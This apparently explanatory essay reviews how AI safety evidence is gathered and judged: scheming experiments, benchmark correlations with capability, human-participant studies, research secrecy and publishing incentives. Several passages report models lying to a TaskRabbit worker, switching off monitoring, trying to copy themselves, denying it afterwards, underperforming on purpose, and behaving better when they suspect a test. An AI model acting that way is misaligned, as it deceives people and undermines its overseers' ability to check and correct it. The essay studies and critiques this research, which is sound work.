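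People exaggerated a story about GPT-4 when they retold it as a machine hiring and deceiving a human by itself. Before the model's release in 2023, testers reported that it had claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The model came up with the false excuse itself, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions on the website.

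Controls matter because a large enough collection of transcripts will contain something alarming. If a model produces text that looks like a plot in one run out of a thousand, purely by chance, someone who reads 2,000 runs has a probability of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

of finding at least one. That run tells the reader something only if such runs are more common when the model has a reason to scheme than when it has none.

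Apollo Research ran the best-known experiments of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Apollo gave models a goal, usually with an instruction to achieve it at all costs, and let them come across documents showing that their developers planned to stop them. Some models switched off a monitoring program or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, then denied it when questioned. A sceptic can reply that a model told to achieve a goal at all costs is following its instructions, and that a scenario in which a model finds both a document about its replacement and an easy way to escape resembles many science fiction stories in its training text.

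Apollo had answers to part of this. As the title indicates, the paper was about what models can do, and a contrived test can establish that. Apollo also repeated tests without the strong instruction and still saw some scheming, though less. One of its experiments also had a proper comparison, in which models took an arithmetic test after reading a document that gave them a reason to do either well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34 per cent when it had a reason to do badly. It could clearly do the arithmetic, so the document must have made the difference.

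This comparison meets the demand for a control, but it doesn't settle whether "scheming" is the right word, because a model playing the part suggested by the document would produce the same numbers as one that wants to survive. The difference matters a great deal to someone predicting what the model will do in a new situation, though it may matter little to someone deciding whether to let it run a power station.

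In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model by training it to reason about a written rule against them before it acted. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model was also more likely to state that it was probably being tested. Models tend to behave better when they treat a situation as a test, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

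The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 weakens the complaint that AI systems hide things only in tests designed to tempt them, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking, not looking for scheming. However, it is a single incident without a control group.

### When a safety score measures something else

Benchmarks can provide firmer evidence than transcripts because every model answers the same questions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or only a model's general capabilities.

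They first gave each model a score for general capability. They took its results on a range of standard tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and rescaled each test so that the average model scored zero and the typical spread was one. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j, its capability score is

cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₖzᵢₖ,

with the weights w chosen to spread the models out as widely as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It captured about three-quarters of all the variation between models, so a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

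They then ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value near 1 means that a developer could improve the safety score just by building a stronger model.

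Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. Developers had used it as a test of honesty, but a model can give a false answer because it does not know the true one.

The other result concerns calibration, which means being right as often as one claims to be. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. It had a correlation of about 0.95 with capability. Another popular measure, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, is more direct, and its correlation with capability was only about 0.2. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and its stated confidence is always 60 per cent, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and its stated confidence is always 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but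 the second has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.09 rather than 0.24) because it is right more often.

Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures that do not improve automatically. (The word has another use. Transformer applies it to company leaders who warn that their products could be catastrophic and then offer their own safety research as reassurance.)

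The test is useful, but a high correlation does not mean that a problem is harmless or solved. A model that gives wrong medical advice because it lacks knowledge can kill a patient, and a more capable model that makes fewer such mistakes is safer in the broad sense. The correlation can also mislead when the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training, because then even a perfect measure of safety would rise with capability. Nor does a low correlation prove that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero.

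In 2025, several of the same researchers followed their own advice and released MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate about facts but no more honest, which TruthfulQA could not have shown.

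### Ten people or a benchmark

A benchmark can also miss a harm by leaving out the people who suffer it. One researcher interviewed for a 2026 study by Bo et al. complained that colleagues choose an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then call it the measure of goodness. In the study's survey, researchers rated how useful methods with and without human participants are for four risks, including loss of skills, biased decisions and human extinction.

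For current risks, social researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than other methods. This advantage was 0.33 points smaller for distant risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. If these differences add together, the advantage for distant, serious risks such as human extinction was about 0.41 points among social researchers and 0.09 among technical ones. The smaller advantage is partly reasonable, since nobody can run a trial of extinction. But researchers can run experiments with people on steps that might lead to it, such as whether an AI system can manipulate its supervisor or whether officials stop checking its advice.

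The interviewees gave good and bad reasons for avoiding studies with human participants. Some considered existing experiments badly controlled, and others pointed out that companies update their models faster than anyone can recruit participants. But some just found human data messy or low in prestige. Cost is also a large obstacle. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of how people work with AI because it would have cost $300,000.

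Bo and colleagues also warned against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look well founded. They themselves advocate research with people, and their interviewees, who volunteered, probably do too, so the interviews may understate resistance to it.

### Results that stay private

Some safety researchers want certain results kept unpublished. MIRI made secrecy its default in 2018, and the rules of the Future Fund's prize asked entrants not to publish concrete proposals for building artificial general intelligence. Entrants who were unsure about an essay could ask for private feedback first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by contrast, would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge a close-knit community's claims. Both positions are sensible for most papers, but they conflict over the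 few that are both important and dangerous, where wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding a result would be a serious mistake.

OpenAI's GPT-2 is a well-known test of withholding. In February 2019 the company announced the language model but held back the full version, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. In August two recent Brown University graduates released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Withholding cannot keep a model secret for long if two graduates can reproduce it. In this case it delayed access by at most a few months, though that could be valuable if somebody uses the time to prepare.

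Results stay secret longer when the work is expensive or the idea is hard to find, and these are also the results outsiders are least able to check. Outsiders cannot replicate a private result, and they often cannot replicate a published one about a closed model. The company may have since altered or retired the model, or may never have given them access to the version in the paper.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to danger. Transformer reports that around 2022, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. He said that people avoided projects they did not expect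 to get approved, so some research is never done. A former researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

If a company approves reassuring studies for publication more readily than worrying ones, the published record is distorted even if every paper is correct. Suppose it completes ten reassuring studies and ten worrying ones, and publishes nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones. Readers see fourteen sound papers, of which about 36 per cent are worrying, although half of the completed studies were. Stricter refereeing would not correct this, because the referees never see the other six studies. Medicine has the same problem with drug trials, and many countries now require companies to register a trial before it starts.

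The evidence about OpenAI comes from anonymous former employees, so it may not describe the company fairly, and other developers may differ. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing information, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its agents had broken into outside organisations. But outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how much a company has withheld.

### Problems that fit in a paper

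Many safety researchers outside universities doubt that academic publishing would improve their work, even if it were fast and open. A doctoral student needs several accepted papers in about five years, and referees like clear results on familiar tests. Students therefore have a strong reason to measure how often a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions rather than work out how to control a machine cleverer than its makers. If most people do this, the field will produce thousands of papers but make little progress on the problem that worried its founders.

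Some evidence supports this charge. An interviewee of Bo and colleagues knew someone running a large study with human subjects who wanted to go back to benchmarks because a benchmark can be finished in a few months. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. In the survey, though, researchers rated damage to their careers or publications at only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 as an obstacle to studying people, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of money. These ratings are evidence against careerism as the whole explanation, at least for that kind of research, though the lack of time may itself come from pressure to publish.

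Research outside universities is also subject to fashion. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that nobody could resist a subject with students, grants and free pizza. A donor can fund work on a hard problem for ten years without a publication, which a university department rarely will, but a donor can also fund a mistaken idea for that long.

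The central problem is also hard to referee because researchers don't agree on what progress would look like. If a method fails to stop a chatbot from giving out dangerous recipes, anyone can show this with a counterexample. A new way of thinking about agency can't be tested this way, so a reader has to trust either the author or a long argument. Peer review handles such work badly but is no less necessary, because researchers need critics more when experiments can't contradict them.

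*An alignment journal coming soon*, by the editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announces a planned journal that will concentrate on theory. It is meant for work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but would probably be rejected by a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a benchmark score. The journal will pay and name its referees, who will write a summary of each accepted paper's weaknesses and who should read it. The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. Their advisers include Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

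The journal's plans leave some problems unsolved. It will not publish experimental replications at first, partly to keep its scope narrow, and one of its organisers thinks replication matters less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The ape-language episode suggests otherwise, since it depended on someone re-examining old data. A reader asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, which he considered the heart of the alignment problem. The reply was that it can only review subjects for which it finds a good editor, and that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new journal. Finding referees may be just as difficult, as it was for Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI's work in 2016.
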